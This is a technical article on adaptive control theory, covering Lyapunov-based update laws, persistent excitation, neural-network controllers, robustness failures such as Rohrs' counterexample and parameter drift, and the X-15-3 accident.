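Setting dk/dt = γx² makes the bracket zero, whatever k\* is. That leaves dV/dt = −(k\* − a) x², which is never positive, so x and k both stay bounded. Integrating dV/dt shows that the integral of x² over all time is at most V(0)/(k\* − a). Since x also changes at a bounded rate, it must go to zero by Barbalat's lemma. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) gives the same law for plants with several states and outputs.

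This loop also has an exact solution. The quantity γx² + (k − a)² never changes, so the state and gain move along half an ellipse. The table shows four cases with a = 1 and a gain that starts at zero.

| Learning rate γ | Starting state | Largest state | Final gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.005 | 2.005 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 2.41 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.14 | 2.41 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.005 | 11.05 |

The final gain depends on the start and the learning rate, and it never equals a. Starting close to the target doesn't guarantee that the state stays close. With γ = 1, even a tiny initial state grows to about 1 before the gain is large enough to stop the growth. This is consistent with the proof because V includes both the state and the gain, so it is large at the start if the gain is wrong. A higher learning rate reduces the peak in the state but can leave the gain far higher than necessary. The gain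 also never falls, so a disturbance that keeps x away from zero would raise it forever, which is an example of parameter drift.

### Following a reference model

Usually the plant has to follow commands in a specified way, as an aircraft follows its pilot's stick. In model reference adaptive control, the engineer simulates an ideal system that responds to the command r as the plant should:

dx_m/dt = A_m x_m + b r.

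Every eigenvalue of A_m has a negative real part. Suppose that the plant is

dx/dt = A_m x + b (u − θᵀx),

with θ a vector of unknown constants. The unknown part enters through the same channel as the input, so a controller that knew θ could cancel it exactly. Engineers call this the matching condition. Without θ, the controller applies u = θ̂ᵀx + r, using an estimate θ̂. The tracking error e = x − x_m and the parameter error φ = θ̂ − θ then satisfy

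de/dt = A_m e + b φᵀx.

The derivation follows the scalar case.

1. Choose a positive definite Q and solve A_mᵀP + P A_m = −Q for P. The error energy eᵀPe has derivative −eᵀQe + 2(eᵀPb)(φᵀx), and the sign of the last term is unknown.
2. Add φᵀΓ⁻¹φ, where Γ is a positive definite matrix of learning rates. Since θ is constant, this adds 2φᵀΓ⁻¹(dθ̂/dt) to the derivative.
3. Set dθ̂/dt = −Γ x (eᵀPb). The two terms containing φ cancel, leaving dV/dt = −eᵀQe.

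The rule uses only measured signals and known matrices. The cancellation works because the parameter error enters de/dt linearly, multiplied by a measurable vector called the regressor, which here is the state x.

If the strength of the input is also unknown, the controller needs a second adjustable gain on r, and the proof requires the sign of the input's effect to be known. Measuring only some of the states complicates the design more. Annaswamy and Fradkov explain that the simple rule then requires an output that responds to the input with little lag, and that other plants need more elaborate designs. A digital controller updates in finite steps, which add a term in the square of each update. The learning rule does not cancel this term, so the steps have to be small or suitably scaled.

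Lyapunov design replaced an earlier approach based on gradients. In 1958, Whitaker and colleagues proposed the MIT rule, which changes each parameter in the direction that reduces the squared tracking error. This rule can make the loop unstable. Researchers including Grayson (1963), Shackcloth and Butchart (1965) and Parks (1966) turned to Lyapunov's method instead. Annaswamy and Fradkov point out that the MIT rule used only part of a Lyapunov function, since its cost includes the tracking error but not the parameter error.

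### What the proof establishes

*Integration of adaptive control and reinforcement learning for real-time control and learning* (Annaswamy, Guha and colleagues, 2021) states the standard theorem that the tracking and parameter errors stay bounded from any starting values, and that the tracking error goes to zero if the regressor is also bounded. In the design above, the regressor is automatically bounded because x is the sum of e and x_m, which are both bounded.

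The theorem doesn't guarantee that θ̂ converges to θ. Suppose a controller has two adjustable gains, u = θ̂x + k̂r, the command r is constant at 1, and the plant state x settles at 1. If holding it there takes an input of 1, the gains (−2, 3) and (−5, 6) both provide it, so tracking is perfect with either pair. The update then stops because the error e that drives it is zero. A wrong pair causes an error again only when the command starts to vary. Boffi and Slotine (2019), in *Implicit regularization and momentum algorithms in nonlinearly parameterized adaptive control and prediction*, show that when many parameter vectors fit, standard update rules favour the one with the smallest Euclidean norm, which need not be the true one.

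The theorem doesn't give a decay rate either. The derivative of V, −eᵀQe, is zero whenever e is zero, however wrong θ̂ is, so V need not shrink by any fixed proportion. The argument that bounds V under a disturbance assumes that it does, so that argument doesn't apply here.

### Persistent excitation

To get a decay rate, the regressor must be varied enough to expose every parameter error. A vector signal y(t) is persistently exciting if there is a window length T > 0 and a level α > 0 such that

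∫ y(τ) y(τ)ᵀ dτ ⪰ α I, integrating from t to t + T, for every t.

The symbol ⪰ means that the left side minus the right has no negative eigenvalue, so the condition requires the integral of (wᵀy)² over each window to be at least α for every unit vector w. The constant signal (1, 1) fails because it has no component along (1, −1). Any signal that decays to zero also fails. The signal (1, sin t) satisfies the condition with T = 2π and α = π.

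A plain estimator shows why exponential convergence needs this condition. Suppose that the learner measures yᵀθ, predicts yᵀθ̂, and corrects θ̂ in proportion to the difference, so that

dφ/dt = −y yᵀφ.

The squared error ‖φ‖² then falls at the rate 2(yᵀφ)². An error at right angles to y doesn't shrink at all, and if y never turns towards it, it stays forever. Persistent excitation ensures that ‖φ‖² falls by at least a fixed fraction in every window, which amounts to exponential convergence. In *Convergence Properties of Adaptive Systems and the Definition of Exponential Stability*, Jenkins, Annaswamy and colleagues (2018) derive the fraction

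2α² / [y_max² T (1 + y_max² T)²],

where y_max bounds the size of the signal. The formula is very cautious. For (1, sin t) it guarantees a fall of less than 1 per cent per window, while the actual fall is over 90 per cent.

### Exciting the command is not enough

The estimator receives its signal from outside, but in model reference adaptive control the regressor is the plant's own state x, which depends on what the controller has learned so far. The engineer chooses only the command, so researchers moved the excitation condition from the regressor to the command. A varied enough command makes the reference model's state x_m persistently exciting, and since x approaches x_m, x eventually becomes exciting too.

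Many later authors concluded that such a loop is exponentially stable in the large. This means that one pair of constants κ and ν satisfies

‖z(t)‖ ≤ κ ‖z(0)‖ e^(−νt)

for every starting error z = (e, φ). Jenkins and colleagues proved that this is false. They note that the original proofs had carefully claimed exponential convergence, and that others changed the wording to exponential stability.

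Their counterexample has a single state and a single parameter. With simple numbers, let the reference model be dx_m/dt = −x_m + 1, resting at x_m = 1, which is excitation enough for one parameter. The adaptive loop is

dx/dt = (φ − 1) x + 1, dφ/dt = −x (x − 1).

If φ starts at −100, the feedback is far too strong and holds x at about 0.01. This makes the regressor almost zero, so learning nearly stops. Halving the parameter error takes about 3,850 time units from φ = −100, compared with about 48 from φ = −10. Jenkins and colleagues prove that in this region the time needed to shrink the error to a given fraction of its initial size grows at least in proportion to that size. There is therefore no single limit on the halving time for all starts, which exponential stability in the large would require.

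The loop still converges from every starting point, but how fast depends on where it starts. When there are disturbances, an exponentially stable loop settles into a region whose size is proportional to the disturbance, while this weaker property does not even guarantee that the errors stay bounded. Jenkins and colleagues found the same defect in a newer design that feeds the tracking error back into the reference model to get smoother responses.

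### Robot arms

A plant can be highly nonlinear and still suit this method, provided that the unknown parameters enter linearly. The main example is the controller that Slotine and Li published for robot arms in 1987. If q is the vector of joint angles and τ the vector of motor torques, an arm obeys

M(q) q̈ + C(q, q̇) q̇ + g(q) = τ,

where dots denote time derivatives, M contains the inertias, C the velocity effects and g gravity. All three are nonlinear in q, but they are linear in a suitable list of parameters. For a single link of mass m on a rod of length l with friction coefficient c, the equation is ml² q̈ + c q̇ + mgl sin q = τ, where g is now the gravitational acceleration. Taking ml², c and mgl as the three unknowns makes it linear, even though m and l appear only in products.

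The controller combines the position and velocity errors into one signal. If q_d is the desired path and q̃ = q − q_d, then

s = dq̃/dt + Λq̃,

with Λ a positive definite matrix. When s is zero, q̃ decays exponentially, so it is enough to bring s to zero. Let q̇_r = q̇ − s, which is the desired velocity adjusted for the position error. Linearity in the parameters means that

M q̈_r + C q̇_r + g = Y a,

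where Y is a matrix of known functions and a is the vector of unknown parameters. The controller applies τ = Y â − K s, with K positive definite, and updates its estimate by

dâ/dt = −Γ Yᵀ s.

The Lyapunov function is V = ½ sᵀM s + ½ (â − a)ᵀΓ⁻¹(â − a), which resembles kinetic energy plus a penalty for parameter error. Because M changes as the arm moves, differentiating V produces the extra term ½ sᵀ(dM/dt − 2C) s. This term is zero if C is written in the standard way, because dM/dt − 2C is then skew-symmetric. The update rule cancels the terms in â − a, leaving dV/dt = −sᵀK s. The arm therefore follows its path even if the engineer doesn't know its masses, and, as before, the estimates need not be correct.

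If an unknown parameter appears inside a nonlinear function, such as the speed in an exponential friction law, the model's error is no longer a known vector multiplied by the parameter error, and the cancellation fails. Boffi and Slotine attribute this to a loss of convexity, and prove convergence for special cases where the model is monotonic or convex in its parameters.

### Neural networks and the error that remains

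A neural network offers a way to control a plant whose equations are unknown. The simplest version fixes everything except the last layer. For a scalar plant dx/dt = f(x) + u, write

f(x) = W\*ᵀσ(x) + ε(x),

where σ(x) is a list of fixed functions, W\* contains the best weights and ε is the error that remains even with those weights. The network is linear in W\*, so the earlier derivation applies. Sanner and Slotine built a controller of this kind from Gaussian functions in 1992.

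Let e = x − x_d be the tracking error and let the controller apply u = dx_d/dt − κe − Ŵᵀσ(x). With the update dŴ/dt = γσ(x)e, the unknown weights cancel from the derivative of V = ½e² + ‖Ŵ − W\*‖²/(2γ), but ε does not:

dV/dt = −κe² + eε.

If |ε| ≤ ε̄, V certainly falls only while |e| is above ε̄/κ. Closer to the target it can rise, so the proof no longer shows that e goes to zero, or even that the weights stay bounded. Engineers therefore either confine the weights to a preset region, the projection method that Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues (2011) use in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, or add a leakage term −γλŴ to the update, which pulls the weights towards zero. With leakage,

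dV/dt ≤ −μV + d, where μ = min(κ, γλ) and d = ε̄²/(2κ) + λ‖W\*‖²/2.

V therefore ends up at or below d/μ, a property called ultimate boundedness. The leakage also adds to d, so d stays positive even for a perfect network.

A network can approximate a general function only on a limited region, so the bound ε̄ holds only there. The proof therefore requires the initial value of V to be small enough that the state cannot leave the region. Unlike the guarantee for model reference adaptive control, this one does not hold from every initial state.

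### Updating every layer

A deep network can learn its own σ, so the designer doesn't have to choose good fixed functions. But the weights of its inner layers sit inside nested nonlinear functions, so the network is not linear in them. *Lyapunov-Based Deep Residual Neural Network (ResNet) Adaptive Control* (Patil, Le and colleagues, 2024) reports that the classical laws covered networks with one hidden layer, and that later designs used a Lyapunov law to update the output layer online and retrained the inner layers in batches from recorded data. In 2022, Patil, Dixon and colleagues published the first Lyapunov-derived update laws for every layer.

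Their method approximates the network Φ by a straight line in its weights, around the current estimate θ̂:

Φ(x, θ\*) = Φ(x, θ̂) + Φ′(x, θ̂)(θ\* − θ̂) + remainder.

Here θ\* is the ideal weight vector and Φ′ is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to all the weights. Φ′ takes the place of the regressor, and the update is

dθ̂/dt = Γ Φ′ᵀ e.

The chain rule gives Φ′, as in ordinary network training, but the tracking error drives the update. The remainder grows with the square of the weight error. No update cancels it, so the proof treats it as another disturbance and requires a bound on it. *Lyapunov-Based Deep Neural Networks for Adaptive Control of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems* (2024) bounds it by projecting the weights, but this bound holds only while the state is bounded.

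Patil and colleagues (2024) extend the laws to residual networks, in which shortcuts carry a layer's input past the layers that follow. They prove that the tracking error goes to zero despite the approximation error, using an analysis that permits discontinuous signals. A discontinuous control term can achieve this by pushing towards the target with a fixed strength greater than the remaining approximation error, though in practice it may switch very rapidly. The theorem assumes that the engineer knows a bound on the size of the ideal weights. The researchers ran 10,000 simulations from random initial weights and compared the lowest-cost run for each architecture. The best residual network run did 64 per cent better in tracking and approximation than the best fully connected one, but a controller on a real machine gets only one set of initial weights.

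These laws, like the classical ones, don't identify the plant. In *Simultaneous Online System Identification and Control using Composite Adaptive Lyapunov-Based Deep Neural Networks*, Patil, Griffis and colleagues (2023) add a prediction error to the update. The prediction error requires the acceleration, which they cannot measure, so they estimate it with an observer. They prove that the tracking, observer and weight errors are ultimately bounded. Under persistent excitation, the tracking and weight errors converge exponentially to a neighbourhood of zero. They tested the controller in simulation on a two-link arm and an underwater vehicle. The vehicle occasionally lost its state measurements, and the network predicted its motion until they returned.

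Their theorem requires the effect of the inputs to be known and at least as many independent inputs as directions of motion, which excludes an ordinary quadrotor unless the method is adapted. It also assumes that the regularized fitting loss is strictly convex over the allowed weights. Patil and colleagues acknowledge that deep networks do not generally have this property. They rely on a penalty on large weights to produce it, and warn that too strong a penalty makes the network fit badly. The assumption is demanding because swapping two neurons in a hidden layer changes neither the network's output nor the penalty. A strictly convex loss has only one minimum, so if the allowed set contains both orderings, as a ball around zero does, the two neurons must be identical at that minimum. The same applies to every pair in the layer, so a wide layer would be no more expressive than a single neuron.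 The assumption is therefore plausible only on a smaller, asymmetric set of weights, and the engineer has no obvious way to find one that contains a good fit.

Symmetries can also prevent persistent excitation. In a network of rectified linear units, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones leaves the output unchanged. Φ′ is zero along that direction in weight space, so no command can persistently excite it. *Adaptive Control as an Information Gradient Flow* (2026) notes more generally that continuous symmetries can make the excitation matrix singular, while discrete ones such as swaps only produce several equivalent solutions.

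Other recent papers modify the learning rule. *System Identification and Control Using Lyapunov-Based Deep Neural Networks without Persistent Excitation* (2025) sums its updates over stored measurements, so the plant doesn't have to keep moving in varied ways once the stored data are rich enough. *LyLA-Therm* (2025) adds random exploration to the weight updates and proves ultimate boundedness in a probabilistic sense. *Closing the Loop Inside Neural Networks* (2025) adapts one selected layer to recover from actuator faults and also proves ultimate boundedness, assuming that ideal weights for that layer exist.

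*Adapting Neural Robot Dynamics on the Fly for Predictive Control* (2026) tested a different kind of design on hardware. The researchers trained a network model in simulation, then adapted it while a quadrotor flew with 350 grams of extra payload, a 35 per cent increase in its mass. They adjusted only 100 parameters, equal to about 1 per cent of the number of weights in the network. They also added a separate control method to make the flights more robust, so the flights tested the adaptation and that method together.

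## Why did adaptive controllers with stability proofs go unstable?

By 1980, researchers had proved stability for several families of adaptive controllers. The proofs assume that some setting of the controller's parameters makes the plant match the reference model exactly and that nothing disturbs the loop. Within a few years, simulations showed some of these controllers diverging on plants that broke these assumptions only slightly. The failures had several causes, and fixing one does not always fix another. The earliest failures involved the MIT rule, which had no stability proof.

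### Learning as fast as the plant moves

The MIT rule, the early gradient method, works out how the tracking error depends on each parameter as if the parameters were constant, so it is reliable only when learning is slow compared with the plant. Take a plant whose only unknown is the strength b of its input:

d²y/dt² + dy/dt + y = b u.

The controller applies u = θr, where r is the command, and the reference model has the same equation with r as its input and b = 1. Suppose that b really is 1 and the command is constant, so that the model's output settles at r. The rule is then dθ/dt = −γre, with γ the learning rate and e the tracking error. The error satisfies d²e/dt² + de/dt + e = (θ − 1)r. Differentiating this once and inserting the rule gives a loop with the characteristic equation

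s³ + s² + s + γr² = 0.

By Routh's test, a cubic s³ + as² + bs + c with positive coefficients describes a stable loop exactly when ab > c. This loop is therefore stable only if γr² < 1. At γ = 0.1, it is stable for a command of r = 3 and unstable for r = 3.5, although no fixed θ would destabilize it. At the stability limit, γr² = 1, θ and the output oscillate together at the plant's natural frequency.

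The Lyapunov rule from the previous section, with Q equal to the identity, replaces e by 0.5e + de/dt. The equation becomes s³ + s² + (1 + γr²)s + 0.5γr² = 0, which passes Routh's test for every learning rate and every command. The Lyapunov rule therefore removes this failure, provided the engineer can measure de/dt and has assumed the correct order for the plant.

### Bursting

A self-tuning regulator can run well for a long time, oscillate violently for a short time, and then run well again, which engineers call bursting. Suppose the plant is y(k+1) = 0.5y(k) + 0.5u(k) and the learner estimates the two coefficients as â and b̂. With a constant command r, the input and output both settle at r. From each new measurement, the learner can then infer only that â + b̂ = 1, or equivalently that the plant's steady-state gain, b̂/(1 − â), is 1.

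The certainty-equivalent controller is u = (r − ây)/b̂. With b̂ = 1 − â, the output rests exactly at r whatever â is, so the tracking and prediction errors are both zero even when â is wrong. But â still affects how the real loop responds to a small deviation from r, because each step multiplies the deviation by 0.5 − 0.5â/(1 − â).

| Estimate â | Factor on a deviation |
|---|---|
| 0.5 (true value) | 0 |
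| 0.6 | −0.25 |
| 0.7 | −0.67 |
| 0.75 | −1 |
| 0.8 | −1.5 |

Noise moves the estimates along the line â + b̂ = 1. They move further if the learner discounts old data, as it must to follow a plant that changes. With a discount of 1 per cent per step, a measurement from 1,000 steps ago carries a weight of 0.00004, so data from when the signals last varied barely affects the estimates. Once â passes 0.75, even the smallest deviation grows and changes sign at every step. This variation lets the learner separate the two coefficients again, so the estimates return to about 0.5 and the output settles, after which the drift can start again.

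A theorem that guarantees only bounded signals does not rule out bursts, because each burst ends before the signals grow without bound. A long quiet run is no evidence that the estimates are still good, because quiet signals allow the estimates to drift.

### Drift towards a limit outside the model

Bursting corrects itself because the instability produces good data. A gain that can only rise has no such way back. Take the scalar plant and learning rule of the previous section and add a constant disturbance of 1:

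dx/dt = x + u + 1, u = −kx, dk/dt = x².

For any gain k above 1, the state settles at 1/(k − 1). The disturbance keeps the state away from zero, so the gain keeps rising. If the gain changes slowly enough for the state to stay near its resting value, then dk/dt = 1/(k − 1)², which gives k = 1 + (3t)^(1/3) after the initial transient.

| Time (seconds) | Gain k | State x |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 6 | 0.20 |
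| 333 | 11 | 0.10 |
| 1,171 | 16.2 | 0.066 |

If the equations were complete, this would do little harm, as the state keeps shrinking. But suppose the input passes through two lags of 0.1 seconds each, perhaps in the actuator and a sensor filter, which the designer left out. For a fixed gain, the characteristic equation is

s³ + 19s² + 80s + 100(k − 1) = 0,

and Routh's test requires 19 × 80 > 100(k − 1), or k < 16.2. The gain reaches that value after roughly 1,170 seconds. For nearly twenty minutes, the regulation error gets steadily smaller, and then the loop begins to oscillate. The oscillation makes x² larger, which raises the gain faster.

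A smaller disturbance only delays the instability. The time to instability grows with the inverse square of the disturbance, so a disturbance of size 0.1 takes about 32.5 hours to cause it. In *Adaptive Control for Linear Uncertain Systems with Unmodeled Dynamics Revisited*, Nguyen constructs a disturbance that makes the gain grow without limit even though both the disturbance and the state fade to zero. In his numerical example, the state falls from 1 to about 0.03 over 5,000 time units while the gain reaches about 190 in magnitude.

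### Rohrs' counterexample

Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, demonstrated such failures in published algorithms. Their plant has the transfer function

2/(s + 1) × 229/(s² + 30s + 229).

The designer assumes only that the plant is first-order, like the first factor. The second factor is unmodelled dynamics, a fast, well-damped response that barely affects slow signals. The reference model is 3/(s + 3), and the controller is u = k_y y + k_r r. The gains k_y and k_r start at −0.65 and 1.14, and both learning rates are one. Without the second factor, gains of −1 and 1.5 would match the model exactly and the stability proof would apply. With it, the loop is stable under fixed gains as long as k_y is above about −17.0, so the starting gains seem to have plenty of margin.

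| Command r | Disturbance on the output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | none | unstable |
| 0.3 + 2 sin 8t | none | settles |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | unstable |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 8t | k_y drifts until the loop is unstable |
| 0 | 3, constant | k_y drifts until the loop is unstable |

At 16.1 radians per second, the plant's output lags its input by exactly half a cycle, so a correction at that frequency arrives with the wrong sign. The learning rule multiplies the error by a measured signal, integrates the product and multiplies it by the signal again. When the error and the signal share a frequency, the result contains a sinusoid at that frequency whose amplitude grows with time. The half-cycle lag makes that sinusoid reinforce the error. In the first test, the output diverged while both gains were still well within the range where the system would be stable if the gains were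 fixed.

The gain drifts in the last two tests by the same mechanism as in the scalar example. With r = 2, the rule for k_r keeps the average error at zero, but the measured output and the error still contain the same leftover sinusoid, of amplitude A. Since dk_y/dt = −ye, the gain k_y falls at an average rate of A²/2, whatever the sinusoid's frequency. In a further run, Rohrs and colleagues used unmodelled dynamics with less damping and a disturbance of only 0.1 sin 8t. The gain drifted more slowly, but a smaller change was enough to destabilize the loop, which failed in about the same time.

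### Was poor excitation to blame?

Every physical plant has some fast dynamics that the model omits and is subject to disturbances. Rohrs and colleagues therefore concluded that existing adaptive algorithms "cannot be used with confidence in practical designs". Bernie Cyr and Petar Kokotović had pointed out errors in the simulations that the group presented in 1982, and the group's 1983 report corrects those errors.

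Karl Johan Åström and Brian Anderson replied that poor excitation explained much of the trouble. The tests partly support this. In three of the five, the command is constant, so the data do not determine both gains, and even a small bias can make k_y drift. In the first test, the command varies, but most of its power is at a frequency where a first-order model is badly wrong.

Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985), in *On a stability criterion for continuous slow adaptation*, made the role of the signals precise. Let H be the transfer function through which a parameter error affects the tracking error, and suppose that the loop with fixed parameters is stable. For one adjustable parameter and a periodic signal, sufficiently slow learning is stable if

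Σ pᵢ Re H(jωᵢ) > 0,

and unstable if the sum is negative. Here pᵢ is the signal's power at the frequency ωᵢ and Re denotes the real part. Power at frequencies where Re H is positive helps the learner, and power where it is negative misleads it. The classical proofs required Re H to be positive at every frequency, which a plant with unmodelled lags rarely satisfies.

The criterion can be worked out for Rohrs' first test if k_y stays at −0.65 and only k_r adapts, slowly. At 16.1 radians per second, Re H is about −0.07 times its value for a constant signal. The constant part of the command contributes 0.3² = 0.09 to the sum, and the sinusoid contributes −0.07 × 1.85²/2, or about −0.12. The sum is negative, so the learning is unstable. It would have been stable if the sinusoid's amplitude had been below about 1.6.

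This result only partly supports the reply to Rohrs. It confirms that stability depends on the signals, and Nguyen notes that a different frequency or starting gain can stabilise the first test. But Kokotovic and colleagues also show that parameters can drift even when the signals are persistently exciting and the learning rate is arbitrarily small. The excitation has to be at frequencies where the model is accurate. Their result is local because it assumes that the signals do not depend on what the controller has learned.

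The original complaint is harder to answer for disturbances, because an engineer can keep high frequencies out of the command but cannot choose the disturbance. A slowly varying command would keep both gains near useful values, but it would also move a plant that may be supposed to stay still.

The two groups also reached different conclusions about filtering. Rohrs and colleagues found that a low-pass filter on the error only lowers the dangerous frequency. Kokotovic and colleagues found that a filter can improve stability if the engineer knows roughly where Re H is negative. In their arrangements, the filter multiplies each term of the sum by its own squared magnitude, which is never negative, so it shrinks the harmful terms without adding the phase lag that would make other terms harmful.

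### Remedies and their costs

The usual remedies change the learning rule. The drift example, with a disturbance of 1 and a stability limit of k = 16.2, gives a simple comparison.

| Remedy | Learning rule | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | dk/dt = x² | unstable after about 1,171 seconds |
| Dead zone | x², but only while x exceeds 0.1 in size | k stops at 11 |
| Projection | x², but k may not exceed 10 | k stops at 10 |
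| Leakage | x² − 0.001k | k settles at about 10.7 |
| Normalisation | x²/(1 + x²) | unstable after about 1,186 seconds |
| Slow adaptation | 0.01x² | unstable after about 32.5 hours |

A dead zone stops the learning when the error is small enough that a disturbance could have caused it. To set that threshold, the engineer has to know how large disturbances can be. If the disturbance in the example were 2 instead of 1, the gain would keep growing until it reached 21, which is past the limit. Even with the right threshold, the controller leaves errors smaller than 0.1 uncorrected.

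Projection requires a different kind of prior knowledge, namely a range of gains that includes a good one and excludes the dangerous ones. A cap of 10 works here because the plant's coefficient is 1. If the coefficient were 12, the capped controller could never stabilise the plant.

Leakage, also called σ-modification, counters drift without needing a bound on the gain, but it can cause bursting because it pulls the gain down even when the gain is correct. In the example, the leakage rate must be above about 0.00027 to keep the gain below 16.2. At 0.001, with the disturbance gone, the gain leaks below 1 and the plant becomes unstable again. If the gain starts at 2 with no disturbance, it falls to about 0.4 before the state becomes noticeable, and the state then rises to about 0.6 before the gain recovers. After a series of smaller bursts, the state settles at a magnitude of about 0.03, not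 zero.

Normalisation divides the update by a measure of signal size. It solves the problem with the MIT rule because it replaces γr² with γr²/(1 + r²), which never exceeds γ however large the command r is. However, it slows learning when signals are large, which may be when fast learning matters most. It does almost nothing to prevent drift, because the signals during drift are small.

Slow adaptation also prevents the failure of the MIT rule, but it only delays drift. It is a poor choice for an unstable plant, which needs a stabilising gain quickly. With a learning rate of 0.01, zero initial gain and no disturbance, even a tiny initial state grows to about 10 before the controller brings it under control. Kokotovic and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the loop is stable before learning begins.

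According to Nguyen, the robust modifications all lose exact tracking. In his example, the output should settle at 1. It settles at 1.28 with leakage at a rate of 0.2, and at 1.5 with his own "optimal control modification", a form of leakage that grows with the size of the signals. In return, the loop tolerates a delay of about 0.28 seconds when learning is very fast, while a delay of 0.002 seconds destabilised the standard controller.

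He also applied his modification to Rohrs' plant. As learning becomes infinitely fast, the loop approaches a fixed linear system with a calculable stability margin. The loop is stable if the modification parameter is above 0.117. At 0.426, it can tolerate another 45 degrees of phase lag. By his formula, the output then settles at about 90 per cent of a constant command. However, the calculation uses the plant's complete transfer function, including the factor the designer was not supposed to know.

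### L1 adaptive control

Chengyu Cao and Naira Hovakimyan published L1 adaptive control in 2008 as a way to learn fast without sending fast corrections to the actuator. The controller runs a predictor alongside the plant and adjusts an estimate of the unknown forces until the prediction matches the measured state. It then passes the correction that cancels the estimated forces through a low-pass filter before sending it to the actuator. The method is named after the norm in its stability condition, which limits how large the uncertainty may be for a given filter.

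Critics object that the scheme stops being adaptive in any useful sense when learning is fast. A scalar case shows why. Write the plant as dx/dt = −x + u + f, where f collects everything the model leaves out. With infinitely fast learning, the estimate equals f, which is dx/dt + x − u. A simple low-pass filter with bandwidth ω then gives the control law

du/dt = −ωu − ωf = −ω(dx/dt + x).

Integrating gives u = −ωx − ω∫x dt, apart from a constant. This is a proportional-integral controller with fixed gains. With ω = 5, the loop in the drift example is stable even with both unmodelled lags, the integral cancels the constant disturbance, and the state goes to zero.

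Whether the linear limit is a defect depends on what one wants from adaptation. Nguyen counts it as an advantage of his own modification, because it makes the loop predictable and its margins computable. But an engineer who wants those margins could build the fixed controller directly. Although the two controllers differ at a finite learning rate, the filter limits how quickly the adaptive one can respond. Widening the filter speeds up the response but reduces the protection against unmodelled dynamics.

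### The X-15-3 accident

An X-15 rocket plane crashed on 15 November 1967, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. Writers on adaptive control often cite the crash as the field's great failure. Nguyen, who misdates it to the early 1960s, says that the instability of adaptive control contributed to it. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014) describe it as the only aerospace flight accident to have killed a crew member aboard a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

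The system was the Honeywell MH-96, which flew only on the third X-15. It did not learn a model of the aircraft, and its design did not rest on a Lyapunov proof. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains that, in pitch and roll, the controller compared the aircraft's rotation rate with the response of a simple reference model and multiplied the difference by a gain. A gain changer raised this gain until the loop began to oscillate slightly, then adjusted it to keep the oscillation below a preset amplitude. The system was therefore meant to operate at the edge of instability, where its response was fastest.

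This worked well on most of the system's 65 flights, and NASA judged it better for flights out of the atmosphere than the fixed-gain controllers of the other two X-15s. But the gain changer inferred the stability margin from a signal that other things could affect. Electrical noise could look like oscillation and drive the gain down. Large, slow signals could saturate the electronics, hide a real oscillation and let the gain rise too far. On two flights, the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll because the tail surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, and pitch commands had used up all their available movement.

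*The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* (Barshi, Statler and Orr), a later reanalysis, reports that arcing in an experiment's motor began to disturb the aircraft's electrical system one minute after launch. NASA's managers had not required environmental testing of the experiment. The disturbance lasted nearly three minutes, during which malfunction lights came on and Adams reported losing his pitch and roll dampers. Meanwhile, the aircraft had begun to drift slowly to the right in yaw. Adams switched to manual control of the small rockets that steered it at high altitude, and the evidence suggests that he misread a two-mode attitude display. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) puts the loss of control at 230,000 feet and nearly Mach 5.

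Adams reported a spin at 10:34:01. The aircraft came out of it after three revolutions, at 10:34:30, in an inverted dive. Seven seconds later, the MH-96 began driving the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate, 26 degrees per second, and 17 seconds after that the aircraft began to break up. Barshi and colleagues attribute the break-up to the structural loads from this oscillation. In NASA's slightly different 1971 account, saturation removed the damping, and the aircraft's own motions after the spin exceeded its structural limits. Both accounts describe the control system as contributing to the break-up, but neither describes adaptation as starting the spin.

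The MH-96 may also have made the earlier minutes worse. According to Barshi and colleagues, one contributing factor was that its gain control let a failure in the system interfere with the pilot's control. They add that the MH-96 had a known tendency to oscillate near maximum gain.

Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2010), in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited*, reexamine how the controller and the aircraft's dynamics might together have caused the crash. They propose a Lyapunov-based replacement controller that accounts for actuator saturation, the limits on actuator movement that the classical proofs ignored. This design would not have stopped the arcing or corrected the display. Barshi and colleagues conclude that ground control could very likely have saved the flight by aborting it when the malfunctions appeared, and that switching off the MH-96 would probably have prevented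 the final oscillation.

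## What does a contraction condition guarantee?

Contraction analysis, which Winfried Lohmiller and Jean-Jacques Slotine introduced in 1998, tests whether any two trajectories of a system approach each other exponentially. If they do, the effect of the starting state fades, and a bounded disturbance can push the system only a bounded distance off course. The proofs behind classical adaptive controllers gave no decay rate, so they could not bound the effect of a small disturbance.

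### The distance between neighbours

Take a system dx/dt = f(x, t) and let δx be a very small displacement between two neighbouring trajectories at the same moment. The displacement obeys

d(δx)/dt = J δx, where J = ∂f/∂x

is the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of f. This equation is linear in δx even when f is not. To measure the displacement, use V = δxᵀM δx, where the metric M(x, t) is a symmetric matrix that may vary from place to place but satisfies m₁I ⪯ M ⪯ m₂I for some positive constants m₁ and m₂. Differentiating V along a trajectory gives the contraction condition

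dM/dt + MJ + JᵀM ⪯ −2λM for all x and t, with λ > 0.

Under this condition, the length √V shrinks at least as fast as e^(−λt). For two trajectories that are far apart, draw a curve between them. Every small piece of the curve shrinks at rate λ, so the whole curve does too, and

‖x₁(t) − x₂(t)‖ ≤ √(m₂/m₁) · e^(−λt) · ‖x₁(0) − x₂(0)‖.

If the condition holds only in some region, this argument works only while the whole curve stays inside it.

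Tsukamoto, Chung and Slotine (2021), in *Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control*, show that, conversely, a suitable metric exists if all trajectories converge exponentially in this sense. Finding the metric is hard, as with Lyapunov functions, but the search is narrower because V is always quadratic in δx.

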